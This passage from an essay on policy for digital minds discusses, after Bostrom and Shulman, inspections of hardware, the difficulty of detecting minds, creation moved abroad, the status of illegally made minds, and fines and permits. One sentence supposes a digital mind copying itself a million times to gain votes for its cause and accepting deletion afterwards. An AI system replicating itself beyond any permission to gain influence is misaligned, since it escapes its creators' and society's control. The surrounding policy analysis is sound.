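Bostrom and Shulman think society must be able to govern what happens on any hardware that could house a digital mind, including privately owned computers. Otherwise an owner could secretly imprison or torture a mind. Bostrom and Shulman suggest something like child protective services. To preserve privacy, the inspector could itself be a digital mind that has full access to the computer, reports only whether a crime is taking place, and then discards its memories of the visit. This would be a strange job for a being with interests, and inspecting a billion computers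 might mean creating many such beings. A tool without interests would be better if it could do the work. Bostrom and Shulman also warn that encryption may make some things easier to hide.

An inspector also needs a way to recognise a digital mind, and researchers have no agreed test. If minds were rare, even an accurate test would wrongly flag many tools. Suppose 1,000 of a million programs are minds, the rest are tools, and a test classifies 99% of each group correctly. It would flag 990 minds and 9,990 tools, so only about 9% of the flagged programs would be minds. A positive result might justify further investigation, but it would not be enough to justify a prosecution.

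### Creation abroad

Strict rules in one country may just move the creation of digital minds to another. In 2011, women from mainland China had about 44,000 babies in Hong Kong, partly to avoid the one-child policy, and a company can move software abroad much more easily than a pregnant woman can travel.

How much this matters depends on the type of cost. A mind made abroad cannot vote or receive a basic income in a country unless the government admits it, and the government could require a bond first. A national limit can therefore protect elections and welfare budgets fairly well. It does little to protect wages, because a foreign mind can do a local bookkeeper's job over the internet. It does nothing about emissions, which warm the whole planet wherever they are produced.

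Bostrom and Shulman warn the most ethically concerned companies and countries not to adopt rules so burdensome that they can no longer compete, and would prefer joint action. The risk of losing out to competitors is a good reason to seek a treaty on copying speed and carbon emissions, but a weaker reason to delay a bond that protects a country's own welfare budget.

### Minds made illegally

China's 2010 census counted about 13 million people without household registration, many of them born outside the birth limits. They had trouble attending school, seeing a doctor or buying a train ticket because of something their parents had done. In the winter of 2015–16 the government ordered officials to register them all. A digital mind made without a permit is equally blameless, and it needs as much support and protection as one made with a permit.

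The penalty should fall on the creator. If a firm gains $10,000 from each illegal mind and has a 10% chance of getting caught, a fine deters it only if it exceeds $100,000 per mind, on top of the unpaid bond. But fines don't deter a mind that owns nothing, and a mind that wants more votes for its cause might accept deletion if it could first make a million copies of itself. Bostrom and Shulman point out that threats of personal punishment don't work on groups whose members will sacrifice themselves, and suggest aiming sanctions at the group's goals or at whoever created the group.

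Officials could frustrate the group's goal without permanently denying the copies votes by admitting them to the electorate gradually, within the annual limit. The demographer David Heer made a similar suggestion for Boulding's scheme, that the government buy enough licences to offset unlicensed births. If a million illegal minds appeared in a country that issued 400,000 permits a year, officials could support them at once and issue no new permits for two and a half years. Lawful creators would have to wait, which would give them a good reason to report anyone they saw breaking the rules.
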